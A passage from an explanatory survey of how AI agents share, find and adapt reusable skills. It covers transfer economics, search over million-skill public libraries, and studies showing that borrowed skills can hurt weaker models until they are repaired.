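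A provider that earns money by answering requests has a better reason to charge for the skill. Suppose it charges $10 per request and makes a profit of $4. Over 20 requests it makes $80, so it would need to sell the skill for at least $84 to cover that lost profit and the $4 cost of sending the skill. The borrower would pay $280 in total to ask each time, or $44 plus the price to acquire the skill. Any price between $84 and $236 leaves both agents better off. The $152 difference is what they save on communication, and the price determines how they split it.

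However, the borrower could then pass the skill to the provider's other customers, so the provider may refuse a price it would otherwise accept. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market where 25 agents can sell their work, makes skills private and non-transferable because real businesses often keep their special capabilities to themselves. SkillFlow's agents hand over code whenever another agent asks, which is more realistic for agents with the same owner than for competitors.

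The price also makes the published results understate how much the two agents save together, because Tagkopoulos and colleagues count it as a cost to the borrower but not as income for the provider. Without the price, asking costs the pair n(2c + e) and acquiring costs 2c + ne, so acquiring saves the pair money from the second use, whatever the price. If every skill is used equally often, leaving out the price raises the pair's saving under the formula from 36% to 64% after 100 tasks and from 69% to 76% after 400.

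This calculation assumes that the skill costs both agents the same to run. A provider with its own graphics processors may run a heavy computation much more cheaply than the borrower can, and *COALESCE* gives such tasks as an example of what to outsource. If running the skill costs the borrower over 2c more than it costs the provider, the pair is better off delegating, however often the borrower needs the skill.

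### Failed transfers and outdated copies

Tagkopoulos and colleagues assumed that every transfer succeeds, and they list this among their limitations. Suppose instead that a share q of acquired skills work, and that the borrower goes back to asking when one doesn't. It has still paid b + c for the failed skill, so the average number of uses it needs becomes

n > (b + c) / (q(c − e)).

If half the skills work, the break-even point in the example doubles from 9 uses to 18.

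Evidence from copied skills suggests that q is below 1. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) took skills written by three agents and loaded them unchanged into a fourth, Hermes. Two of the sets raised Hermes's score on 75 tasks, but with the set from OpenAI's Codex it scored 37.0%, compared with 37.2% without any skills. The agents did not exchange these skills while running, but the result shows that skills can be copied intact and still not help.

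The model also assumes that a skill works forever. If the city's traffic service changes its web address, the provider can repair its own get_traffic, but the assistant's copy stays broken. An agent that delegates gets the repair without doing anything. A borrower that has to buy each new version at full price must reach the break-even point again with each one. In the example, a skill that changes after every eight uses never reaches that point, even if the agent uses it hundreds of times.

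There is little research on how often this happens to skills passed directly between agents, but studies of public collections suggest it could be common. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), which examined more than 40,000 skills, warns that skills in software projects may become outdated unless people update them along with the code they support. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) notes that skills circulate without version numbers or dependency lists, and that developers mostly reuse them by copying and editing. A borrower may therefore have no way to tell that the original has changed. SkillFlow doesn't solve this, because its registers record who has a skill but not which version.

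Keeping a skill also costs money, because its declaration adds to the cost of every request. In the example, each skill saves the borrower $22 over 400 tasks. That saving is gone if keeping the skill adds 5.5 cents to every task, which is less than 2% of the cost of asking for help once.

The resources needed for communication may not stay fixed either. Tagkopoulos and colleagues point out that the owners of popular skills could face heavy network traffic, and that finding an owner takes more time and storage as a network grows. The first transfer of a skill then takes more resources, but an agent that keeps asking for help uses the extra resources with every request.

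### Later systems

Few later systems let running agents use each other's code. The closest to SkillFlow is *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which ran groups of three agents in separate Minecraft worlds for 30 game days. The agents couldn't meet or exchange materials, but they could use each other's code. At the end of each game day, every agent reviewed what had happened and wrote or revised its skills. The other two could immediately use the new code through a registry that gave read-only access to each agent's library.

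OpenKAGE makes all skill code available to every agent, so an agent doesn't have to find a provider, write a request or pay a price. The model sees only the declarations of the 20 skills with the best records, along with any that match its current goal, which limits how much it has to read when the collection is large.

In OpenKAGE, only the author of a skill can change or retire it, and other agents always use the current version. This avoids the outdated copies that SkillFlow can leave behind. However, the borrower has less control, because it can run the program in its own world but has no copy to keep if the author withdraws the skill. OpenKAGE is therefore somewhere between direct exchange and a shared library.

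The agents often used each other's skills. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model in most of the experiments, an agent had about 132 skills available by day 30, about 44 of which it had written itself. With each of four models, between 62% and 65% of skill calls went to a skill that another agent had written. Picking at random from the final collection would have given about 67%, so there is little sign that the agents preferred their own skills.

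With the DeepSeek model, 94% of the calls to other agents' skills returned without an error, which Yuan and colleagues counted as success. A skill can run without an error and still fail at its task, for example finding iron.

It is less clear whether the sharing was worth the extra computation and time. Compared with agents that had no lasting memory or skills, the OpenKAGE agents made 21% more model calls per game night, processed about 4.2 times as much text and took about 1.6 times as long to complete a run. These figures include reviewing each day and keeping written notes, so they overstate how much sharing alone added.

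Yuan and colleagues also ran the full system without sharing. Obsidian was one of the hardest things to obtain, and players need it to build a portal to a region called the Nether. Six of 30 agents obtained obsidian with sharing and two without. Four reached the Nether with sharing and one without. Average deaths were similar, at 16.2 and 17.4 per agent. The differences favour sharing but are small enough to be due to chance, and all the runs used the same Minecraft world. The agents also shared written lessons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing code.

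An agent can also teach another by writing new skills for it instead of sharing its own. In *Teaching the Harness* (2026), a teacher model studies one particular student, including the software around the student's model, and sets small tests, such as inventories of increasing size, to find out where the student fails. It then writes skills for those failures and checks each one before adding it to the student's library. Afterwards, the student works without the teacher, using what it has acquired. The skills suit the student better than a random copy might, but the teacher does much more work than a SkillFlow provider, which just sends a function it already has.

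In *Socratic Skill Learning* (2026), the student writes the skill. An "Educator" can read the student's recent work and draft, and can explain, ask questions or suggest checks, but can't edit anything. The student tries the advice and decides what to keep. A fresh agent then tests whether the skill works without the conversation that produced it. This resembles how Doug taught Mira to download papers, except that here the researchers planned the teaching and tested the result.

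In several systems, agents learn from each other without direct contact by sending changes to their skills through a central server. In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), agents improve their own skills and send the server only the edits, so users don't have to share records of their work. The server combines the edits and sends each agent a version suited to it. *FedSkillGit* (2026) has a similar design, in which each edit comes with the experience that supports it.

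Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error and needn't use language models, have gone further in choosing what to borrow. *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (2023) describes agents that decide for themselves which learned modules to request from each other and when, without a central coordinator. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (2025) adds a method for choosing among providers, based on how well they perform and how similar their tasks are. Its agents learned faster than both agents working alone and agents that shared everything. The modules are parts of neural networks, so a language-model agent couldn't install them as it would a function. But the results suggest that SkillFlow's agents might also benefit from being more selective.

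A common standard may make direct transfer easier to build. On September 13, 2026, the Model Context Protocol group working on skills completed an extension that lets a server offer skills as well as tools. A connecting agent loads a skill in the same stages as an installed package, but fetches each file from the server (Jones, 2026, *Skills Over MCP*). The server is usually a product such as GitHub rather than another agent, but a developer could use the same method to offer an agent's skills to other agents.

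The standard doesn't ensure that copies stay current. According to Arcade, a software vendor, OpenAI saves a copy of each skill when a developer submits it, and later changes on the server don't reach OpenAI's users. Agents may also not use the skills they're offered. Jones reports that in the group's early experiments, models often ignored the skills and went straight to the tools, sometimes failing before they found the instructions. Telling the model to read the skill first helped, but less so as the context grew longer.

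## Finding the right skill in a large shared library

An agent has to find a skill before it can borrow it. This was easy in the 2025 SkillFlow experiment, which had only two other agents and seven functions to choose from. But a public library may hold a million skills. At about 100 tokens each, their names and descriptions alone would take up 100 million tokens, or 100 times the context window of Claude Fable 5.1.

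An agent's search for a skill in a large shared library can fail in several ways. The library may not contain the skill, or may describe it in words the agent didn't think to search for. It may contain forty similar skills, only one of which works. The agent may also be shown the right skill and never open it.

### Peers, registers and central libraries

A calendar assistant that lacks get_traffic could ask other agents, look in its own skill register or search a central library.

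Asking other agents gets an up-to-date answer. An agent can check which skills it has today and whether its function covers the right city, and it may have private skills that its owner would never publish. But every agent that receives the question needs a model call to read it, even if it has no relevant skill. In a network of 1,000 agents, one broadcast request could take 999 model calls.

Looking up a skill in a register takes very little computation, since ordinary code looks up the name. A register suits a small group of agents that keep needing the same few skills. However, it lists only what its owner has already learned about the other agents, and it may be out of date. A lookup by exact name also fails if the assistant's model outputs check_roads and the register lists get_traffic.

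One search of a central library covers every contributor, including agents that have stopped running, so the library is the best place to look for a rare skill. But the borrower has to judge an unfamiliar contributor's work from a short description, and some of that work may be useless or harmful.

No experiment seems to compare all three methods on the same tasks. Given the resources each one needs, it may make sense to check the register first, then ask a few likely agents, and then search the library. Tagkopoulos and colleagues mention sharing between peers only as a possible extension of the later, library-based SkillFlow.

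### How large public libraries are

The Agentic AI Foundation began hosting the Agent Skills standard in October 2026. In the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, Jones reports over 1 million skills on the registry skills.sh and nearly 280 million installations. The software company Vercel launched skills.sh as a directory and leaderboard where people can browse skills by category and popularity, according to Vercel's *introducing skills the open agent skills ecosystem*.

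Those figures give an average of about 280 installations per skill, but the number varies widely by type of skill. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026), an early study of the same registry, found that web search skills averaged 1,268 installations, while skills for managing local files averaged only 42. An installation also doesn't show that an agent ever used the skill.

Ling and colleagues found that one registry grew from 2,179 skills on January 16, 2026 to 40,285 on February 5. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that a different registry, SkillsMP, listed 1,640,440 skills by June 6. In July, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from public GitHub repositories for *GitSkills* (2026).

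Many of these files are copies. Only 1,877,981 of the files that Destefanis and colleagues collected had distinct contents. Ling and colleagues found that 46.3% of listings on skills.sh shared a name with at least one other. Duplicates make the best version of a skill harder to find because they spread installations and feedback over many near-identical listings.

Both people and agents write these skills. Jones emphasises the people, such as employees of the marketing company Brainlabs who submit skills for colleagues to review and share. Software writes many others. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a library whose software generated about 20,000 skills from the documentation and main code files of GitHub projects. Results from public libraries therefore partly reflect borrowing from people, even when an agent does the searching.

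### How the later SkillFlow searches

The later version of SkillFlow searches 35,129 skills that Tagkopoulos and colleagues collected through SkillsMP. It begins by having GPT-4o-mini turn the agent's task into short search queries. For a task about filling in a California court form, these included "PDF form automation with Python". The search then narrows the library in four stages:

1. **From 35,129 to 1,000.** A small model has already converted each skill's description into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. It converts five queries in the same way, and the software keeps the skills whose numbers are closest to any of them.
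2. **From 1,000 to 100.** A second model reads one query together with the first 512 characters of each skill, and scores how well they match.
3. **From 100 to 10.** A larger model does the same with up to 4,096 characters, enough to include the whole file for 44.5% of the skills.
4. **From 10 to at most 5.** GPT-4o-mini reads the task and the ten remaining skills, and keeps those that are relevant.

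The first stage measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors **q** and **s**:

sim(q, s) = (**q** · **s**) / (|**q**| |**s**|)

The first stage is quick because the system computes the numbers for every skill in advance. The next two stages are more accurate but must run a model on each pair of query and skill. A typical search takes 35 seconds, including about 26 for the third stage. Running that stage on all 1,000 candidates would take over four minutes.

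The researchers measured what each stage loses using SkillsBench, which pairs 87 tasks with 229 skills written by experts. They placed these matched skills in the library and checked how many the search recovered. On average, the first 1,000 candidates included 90.5% of a task's matched skills, the shortlist of 100 included 77.6%, the shortlist of 10 included 59.5%, and the final selection included 45.5%.

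The first stage worked better when it compared queries with descriptions instead of full skills, probably because code and formatting obscure what a skill is for. Keyword search placed 21.1% of the matched skills in its top five, compared with 41.5% for a search by meaning.

Many of the skills that SkillFlow missed were never mentioned in the task. For example, one task about the game Civilization 6 needed a general skill for working with hexagonal grids. Of the 60 matched skills that ranked lowest or didn't appear at all, 48% had no significant word in common with the query, compared with 4% of those in the top five.

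### Whether the skills it found helped

Tagkopoulos and colleagues then gave the retrieved skills to agents running on two small models. They used 65 of the SkillsBench tasks and 88 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line that has no matched skills. The agents attempted each task three times, with these average pass rates:

| Test and model | No skills | SkillFlow's choice | Matched skills |
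|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, GPT-5-mini | 9.2% | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| SkillsBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 17.4% | 30.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5-mini | 34.8% | 31.8% | None exist |

SkillFlow helped both models on SkillsBench. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 32 of 195 attempts instead of 18, a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.036). On Terminal-Bench, the agent used at least one retrieved skill in about 70% of tasks, but it scored three points lower than it did without them, a drop that could easily be chance.

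The researchers conclude that the quality and coverage of the library limit agents more than the search does. SkillsBench supports the point about coverage, because the library contained the right skills only after the researchers added them. Retrieved skills improved results on 16 tasks, and SkillFlow had found at least one matched skill for each of them. The agent solved none of the four tasks for which SkillFlow found only skills from the public collection. SkillFlow can evidently find a good skill when the library has one, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the public collection had many for these tasks.

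Vercel's own search service gave a similar result. GPT-5-mini's pass rate with it was 9.7%, almost the same as with no skills. The service returned at most one skill per task and had no access to the matched skills.

To explain the difference in quality, Tagkopoulos and colleagues compared the 229 matched skills with the 35,129 public ones. The matched skills weren't significantly longer, but code made up 39% of their text, compared with 24% for the public skills. A script that an agent could run was included in 33.2% of the matched skills and 13.2% of the public ones. In a sample of 300 public skills, a language model classified only 32% as having complete, runnable code and no missing files.

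For example, SkillFlow gave the agent a general guide to editing PDF files for the court form task, but the agent failed all five checks on the form. The matched skill helps with this task because it comes with scripts. However, the comparison doesn't prove that code is what makes a skill useful, since experts wrote the matched skills for these tasks. Those skills might have helped just as much with less code and equally specific instructions.

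The claim that search isn't the main limit is weaker. Tagkopoulos and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini's pass rate with SkillFlow was 84% of its pass rate with the matched skills, but both rates include tasks it could solve with no skills at all. SkillFlow gave GPT-5-mini about 70% of the improvement that the matched skills gave, and Claude Haiku 4.5 less than half. A better search could therefore have helped Haiku a lot.

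### How longer lists affect the choice

An agent still has to choose from the search results, or from all its installed skills if it doesn't search. In the paper on replacing teams with single agents, Li tested how the length of the list affects this choice. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a list of 5 to 200 artificial skills and a task that called for one of them, and asked the models to name that skill.

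Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the results with a formula for a list of N skills:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)<sup>γ</sup>)

Here α is the accuracy with a short list, κ is the length at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The estimates for κ were 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. The fitted curve gives an accuracy of roughly 90% at 20 skills, 70% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200. This is a more gradual fall than the "phase transition" Li describes, in which accuracy holds steady and then suddenly collapses.

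Similar descriptions caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose correctly every time. When Li instead used ten pairs of similar skills, such as one for adding numbers and another for averaging them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. With ten skills and two similar alternatives for each, accuracy was 70% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-4o-mini. Adding longer instructions to each entry made no clear difference.

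This may also explain the result for 200 skills. Li built that list from 40 categories with five skills in each. A model that always found the right category and then guessed would be correct 20% of the time, about what the two models scored. When they were wrong, they may therefore have mostly picked a similar skill from the right category, and in real use some of those skills might have worked.

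Li also had the models choose a category first and then a skill within it. With 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The categories were unusually tidy, because Li had created the skills in groups of three near-synonyms. A public library with thousands of overlapping skills would be much harder to divide into categories.

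### Newer models often load nothing

The models Li tested date from 2024 and only had to choose a skill. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested agents using newer models on 82 real tasks from SkillsBench. They installed the skills matched to those tasks and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills from a public marketplace. The main tests used three open-weight models from early 2026: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

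The agents opened 73.6% of the matched skills when there were no extra skills, and 27.4% when there were 1,000 extra. In about half the runs with 1,000 extra skills, they opened no skill. They rarely opened a wrong one. When Liu and colleagues gave the same models the same list and asked them only to choose skills, they picked 73.9% of the matched ones. The models could still recognise most of the right skills among 1,000 others, but often didn't open them while working on a task.

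The length of the list doesn't explain most of this. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant names and descriptions on ten of the tasks with meaningless placeholders of about the same length, the share of matched skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that each description acts as a small instruction to load the skill if a certain situation arises, and that a thousand of these instructions compete with the task.

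Telling the agent to consider its skills before starting helped less, raising the share to 44.6%. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, opened only the first and failed.

Counting only completed tasks can hide this problem. In a smaller check on 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the matched skills when the library had no extra skills and 30.9% when it had 1,000 extra. Its chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, because it could often solve tasks without the skills. The three open-weight models depended on the skills more, and their average on the same measure fell from 51.6% to 38.6%.

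Searching the library first, as SkillFlow does, prevents most of the harm from irrelevant skills. Liu and colleagues had a model write several queries, retrieved skills close in meaning to those queries, and let the model keep up to five. With 10,000 irrelevant skills in the library, agents solved 50.4% of tasks in three attempts, almost as many as with none. With 1,000 extra skills, searching also cut an agent's token use from nearly 2 million to about 550,000 per run, because the agent no longer reread the whole list at every step. However, the search took about 40 seconds and missed some skills that tasks needed.

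Much smaller libraries can cause the same failure. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) installed between 1 and 30 skills, only one of which was relevant. Most of the drop came as the library grew from 1 to 10 skills, especially for weaker models. Agents again opened no skill more often than they opened the wrong one. The few wrong choices mainly involved skills with broad, overlapping descriptions, such as "test-driven development" and "software architecture".

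The software around a model can also greatly affect how often it opens the right skill. In the main test by Han and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the relevant skill in 32% of tasks when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and 65% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 did so in about 97% of tasks in both. But the models that had used skills best also tended to be worse at leaving a skill alone on 53 tasks that resembled its subject but didn't require it.

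### Searching again during a task

SkillFlow searches once, before the agent starts work. But the agent may discover only later what it needs, for example when a calendar turns out to be in an unfamiliar file format. With *Skill-Venus*, an agent can search again whenever this happens. A query written halfway through a task describes one narrow need, so the researchers trained their search model on such queries, taken from records of earlier tasks. The records also included whether each skill had helped the agent make progress.

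*SkillBrowser* (2026) also lets the agent decide when to search. It prepares several versions of each skill in advance, including a summary of what the skill does, the conditions for using it and examples of queries it should answer. It then combines a ranking based on matching words with one based on matching meaning. Matching words is useful for exact names, such as a file format, while matching meaning can connect "road conditions" with "traffic".

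Searching by similarity can find a good match but miss another skill that it depends on. A skill for booking a meeting room might require the agent to log in first, but the login skill's description would look nothing like the user's request. *SkillDAG* (2026) identifies missing prerequisites as a common weakness of similarity search, along with results that duplicate or interfere with each other. It addresses these problems with a map of how skills relate, which the agent can consult like any other tool.

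*Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) describes a similar map, which records what each skill requires and which other skills can use its output. The underlying library includes manually written links between related skills. Writing links manually is practical for one organisation's collection, but a public library with a million skills would need software to find most of them.

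## Whether a skill written for one agent works in another

An agent can copy a skill intact and still do its tasks no better than before, as happened when Hermes used skills from Codex. Copying succeeds if the files arrive and the new agent's software can load them. Testing whether the skill helps requires running the new agent on the same tasks with and without it and comparing the pass rates. A skill's success with its original agent doesn't reliably predict its success with another, especially when the skill goes from a strong agent to a weak one. Strong and weak agents here differ only in how capable their backbone models are.

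### Skills that made weak agents worse

In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took public skills that improved a strong agent's results and gave them unchanged to weak agents. They used three tests. In SpreadsheetBench, agents carry out spreadsheet edits requested on online forums. In OfficeQA, they work out figures from old US Treasury bulletins, and in DABench they answer data-analysis questions. For SpreadsheetBench, the agents had Anthropic's spreadsheet skill. The strong agents ran on GPT-5.4 and a large version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The skills raised the strong agents' pass rates by 1.3 to 8.5 points.

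The weak agents ran on smaller models from the same two companies. The last column shows their results after Lan and colleagues repaired the skills.

| Test | Weak agent's model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
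| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| OfficeQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| DABench | GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
| DABench | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| DABench | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

In six of the eight setups, the weak agent did worse with the original skill than with no skill. GPT-5.4-mini solved 96 of the 200 spreadsheet tasks without the skill and 79 with it. The same skill helped GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, so a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict whether it will benefit.

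Lan and colleagues suggest that a strong model supplies steps that the skill leaves out. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill includes a script that recalculates a workbook and reports formula errors. After running it, the strong agent often reopened the saved file and looked at the cells it had been asked to change. The weak agent often stopped when the script reported no errors, although a formula can calculate without error in the wrong cell. In one task the weak agent did check the saved file, but it looked at row 4 instead of row 3. Someone who tested the skill only with a strong model would not notice that the checking step was missing.

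Some of the harm seems to have come from rules without exceptions. The original skill required the agent to always write Excel formulas instead of fixed values, while the repaired version allows fixed values if the user asks for them. A strong model may make that exception without being told.

### Finding and repairing the gaps

To repair a skill, Lan and colleagues compare how the two agents use it:

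1. The strong agent attempts 20 training tasks with the original skill, with up to five tries at each. The weak agent then attempts the ones that the strong agent solved.
2. A language model turns both trajectories for a task into lists of labelled steps. Each step gets one of six general roles, such as "execute" or "validate", and a specific label, such as "workbook recalculation check".
3. A second model, the diagnoser, compares the lists. It looks for steps that the weak agent skipped, did badly or did in a different order, for failed steps that the strong agent never took, and for skills that the weak agent didn't open.
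4. The diagnoser groups the gaps that recur across tasks, and a third model edits the skill to close them.
5. The weak agent tries again with the new version. After at most six edits, the researchers keep the version with the best pass rate on 30 other tasks.

They measure the distance between two lists by edit distance, the lowest total penalty for aligning them without reordering either. Pairing two steps adds no penalty if both labels match, 0.5 if only the general role matches, 0.75 if only the specific label matches and 1 if neither does. Each unpaired step also adds 1.

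Suppose the strong agent opens the skill, inspects the workbook, writes formulas, checks the cells and saves the file. The weak agent opens the skill, writes fixed numbers and saves the file. The first and last steps match, so they add nothing to the distance. The two writing steps have the same role and together add 0.5, and the two steps the weak agent skipped add 1 each, so the distance is 2.5. Dividing by the total number of steps, 5 + 3, gives 0.31.

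In the example that Lan and colleagues illustrate, each agent takes five steps and the lowest-penalty alignment has a total penalty of 4.0. Dividing this by 10, the penalty for leaving every step unpaired, gives a normalised distance of 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. This is a larger difference than it may look, because pairing the steps in order gives a penalty of at most 5, so the distance between two five-step runs can't exceed 0.50. The example is at 80% of that maximum.

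A weak agent can follow steps close to a strong agent's and still fail, evidently because it can copy most of a procedure and miss the steps that matter. In four of the six setups where the original skill did harm, it also brought the weak agent's steps closer to the strong agent's. For GPT-5.4-mini on SpreadsheetBench, the average distance between them fell from 0.227 to 0.111, and the pass rate fell too.

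The repair can also take several attempts. An early edit got GPT-4.1-mini to recalculate its workbooks more often, but the model then treated a clean recalculation as proof that it had finished. This problem appeared in seven failed tasks in the next comparison, more than before. The diagnoser proposed a stricter rule requiring the agent to reopen the file twice and check the requested cells, several edited rows and one cell that should not have changed.

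### What the repair achieved

The repaired skills beat the originals in all eight setups. The largest gain over having no skill, by far, was on SpreadsheetBench, where GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate rose from 25.5% to 48.5%, closing 55% of the gap to the strong agent. In the other seven setups, agents scored only 1.5 to 8.7 points higher with the repaired skill than with no skill, which means that much of the repair consisted of undoing harm caused by the original skills. On OfficeQA, GPT-4.1-mini answered 13 of 70 questions correctly with the repaired skill and 12 with no skill.

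Lan and colleagues also tried EvoSkill, an existing method that improves a skill using only the weak agent's failures. With GPT-5.4-mini, it did almost as well as their own method, tying on DABench and trailing by three tasks on SpreadsheetBench and two on OfficeQA. With GPT-4.1-mini, it reached only 36.5% on SpreadsheetBench. Seeing how a strong agent did the work apparently helped GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker model, more.

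The repaired spreadsheet skills also helped the strong agent, GPT-5.4, whose pass rate rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the version for GPT-4.1-mini and to 81.3% with the version for GPT-5.4-mini. (81.3% of 200 tasks isn't a whole number, so either the figure is an error or that run used a different number of tasks.) Lan and colleagues think that GPT-5.4 performs the missing steps inconsistently when they aren't written down. If it had always performed them, adding them to the skill would have made no difference.

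Another possible reason is that the edits taught the agents about SpreadsheetBench. The final skill includes detailed advice on schedule grids and on sheets with names like "Desired Results", which probably came from the training tasks. But some of its advice is more general. On 250 questions from WikiTableQuestions, a test not used in the repair, the repaired skill raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 44.4% to 69.2% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 75.6% to 77.6%.

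Lan and colleagues state two limits of their method. It needs a strong agent and a set of tasks that this agent can solve, since otherwise there is nothing to compare the weak agent with. It also helps mainly when the weak agent fails because it skips or mishandles steps, as better instructions can't do much for a model that can't carry them out.

Repairing a borrowed skill takes dozens of test tasks with known answers and many trial runs, so the borrower must also use the skill more times before its benefits outweigh the effort. Agents with the same model could share that work.

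### Fitting a skill to a model

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, found that weak models don't generally need more detailed instructions, although missing steps might suggest they do. They wrote the same advice at three levels of detail and gave it to four Qwen3 models of different sizes working in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The shortest version was to search every surface and container once before going back to any. The longest broke this into six steps with sample commands.

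The smallest model did best with the middle of the three skill versions, and the two largest did best with the most detailed one. Qwen3-8B, the second smallest, solved 32.1% of tasks without skills and fewer with each version. In its runs, it tended to go straight for the object when it had no skills, while the skills made it explore and deliberate unnecessarily.

Yu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the skills for each of the four models. The stronger model read a profile of each model and records of its failures, proposed changes and tested them in the simulation. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose to 57.9%, and the other three models also did better with the rewritten skills than with any of the alternatives. A single rewrite based on the profile alone took Qwen3-8B only to 27.1%, so the repeated testing mattered a great deal.

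The rewritten skills sometimes contained opposite advice for different models. In a simulated online shop, the smallest model tended to buy products whose colour was only roughly right, so its skill included an instruction to buy only exact colour matches. Qwen3-8B gave up on products too easily, so its skill included an instruction to accept an approximate match for partial credit. Following the other model's rule would probably have made each model's weakness worse.

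It is less clear how much of the improvement came from fitting the skills to each model rather than from improving them generally. GPT-5.4's gains from skills repaired for weaker models suggest that general improvement can be large. The main experiments also used only Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched off, in simulations that automatically report whether the agent succeeded.

### When good skills suit the task

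*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of borrowed skills. It tested 18 combinations of a model and agent software on 87 tasks. Each combination attempted each task three times with the skills matched to that task and three times without. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

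These results are compatible with the harm that Lan and colleagues found. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Lan and colleagues used general skills for spreadsheets, finance or statistics, without selecting tasks on which those skills would help. SkillsBench therefore measures how much a good skill can help on a suitable task, and an agent using another agent's skill should typically expect less. The SkillsBench agents also had the right skills already installed. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that pass rates on 84 of the benchmark's tasks dropped when agents had to decide which skills to load.

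The best skills supplied knowledge that the models lacked. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river data. The matched skill named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this and explained how to calculate it. With the skill, the average pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Gains were smallest in mathematics and software engineering, probably because the models already knew more about those subjects.

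Again, a model's ability poorly predicted how much it gained. The weakest combination of model and software, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least. But GLM 5.1 started near the average and gained 25.7 points, while GPT-5.5 started much higher in the same software and gained 15.8. Gains also varied with the software. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative.

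On 13 of the 87 tasks, the average pass rate was lower with skills than without them. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of 54 attempts, so chance may explain some of these cases. Li and colleagues read the trajectories and found that some skills had led agents to use a more elaborate method than the task required, or steered them away from one that would have worked better. This resembles what happened to Qwen3-8B in the household simulation. Li and colleagues recommend that skill writers state when a skill doesn't apply and include a simpler method to fall back on.

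### Borrowed and self-written skills

An agent could avoid a mismatch with the author's model by writing its own skills. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their combinations. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote a skill for it, under instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill.

| Agent | No skill | Self-written skill | Expert-written skill |
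|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. These figures are weaker evidence about the quality of the skills than they appear, because in 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. A skill can't mislead an agent that doesn't read it, so it is unclear why those agents did so much worse. Claude Code wrote the skill and attempted the task in two sessions of the same trial, and writing the skill sometimes used up the time for the task.

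A few agents followed bad advice. One self-written skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. But the researchers later changed the test to accept answers based on millimetres, so even this may not have been a real failure.

The size of the effect also differs between versions of SkillsBench. Jiang and colleagues reported that in an earlier version, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by an average of only 1.3 points across seven combinations. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that the tasks have changed since then, so the two figures are hard to compare. The skills did not help on average in either version.

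In both versions, the agents wrote their skills before they had done the task. Agents that practise first can do better, as Voyager did in Minecraft. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), an early experiment with agents that use websites, GPT-4o explored each site for 160 rounds. It proposed tasks, such as searching for a product, and attempted them. If a model judged an attempt successful, GPT-4o turned the actions into a Python function, which the system then tested and debugged.

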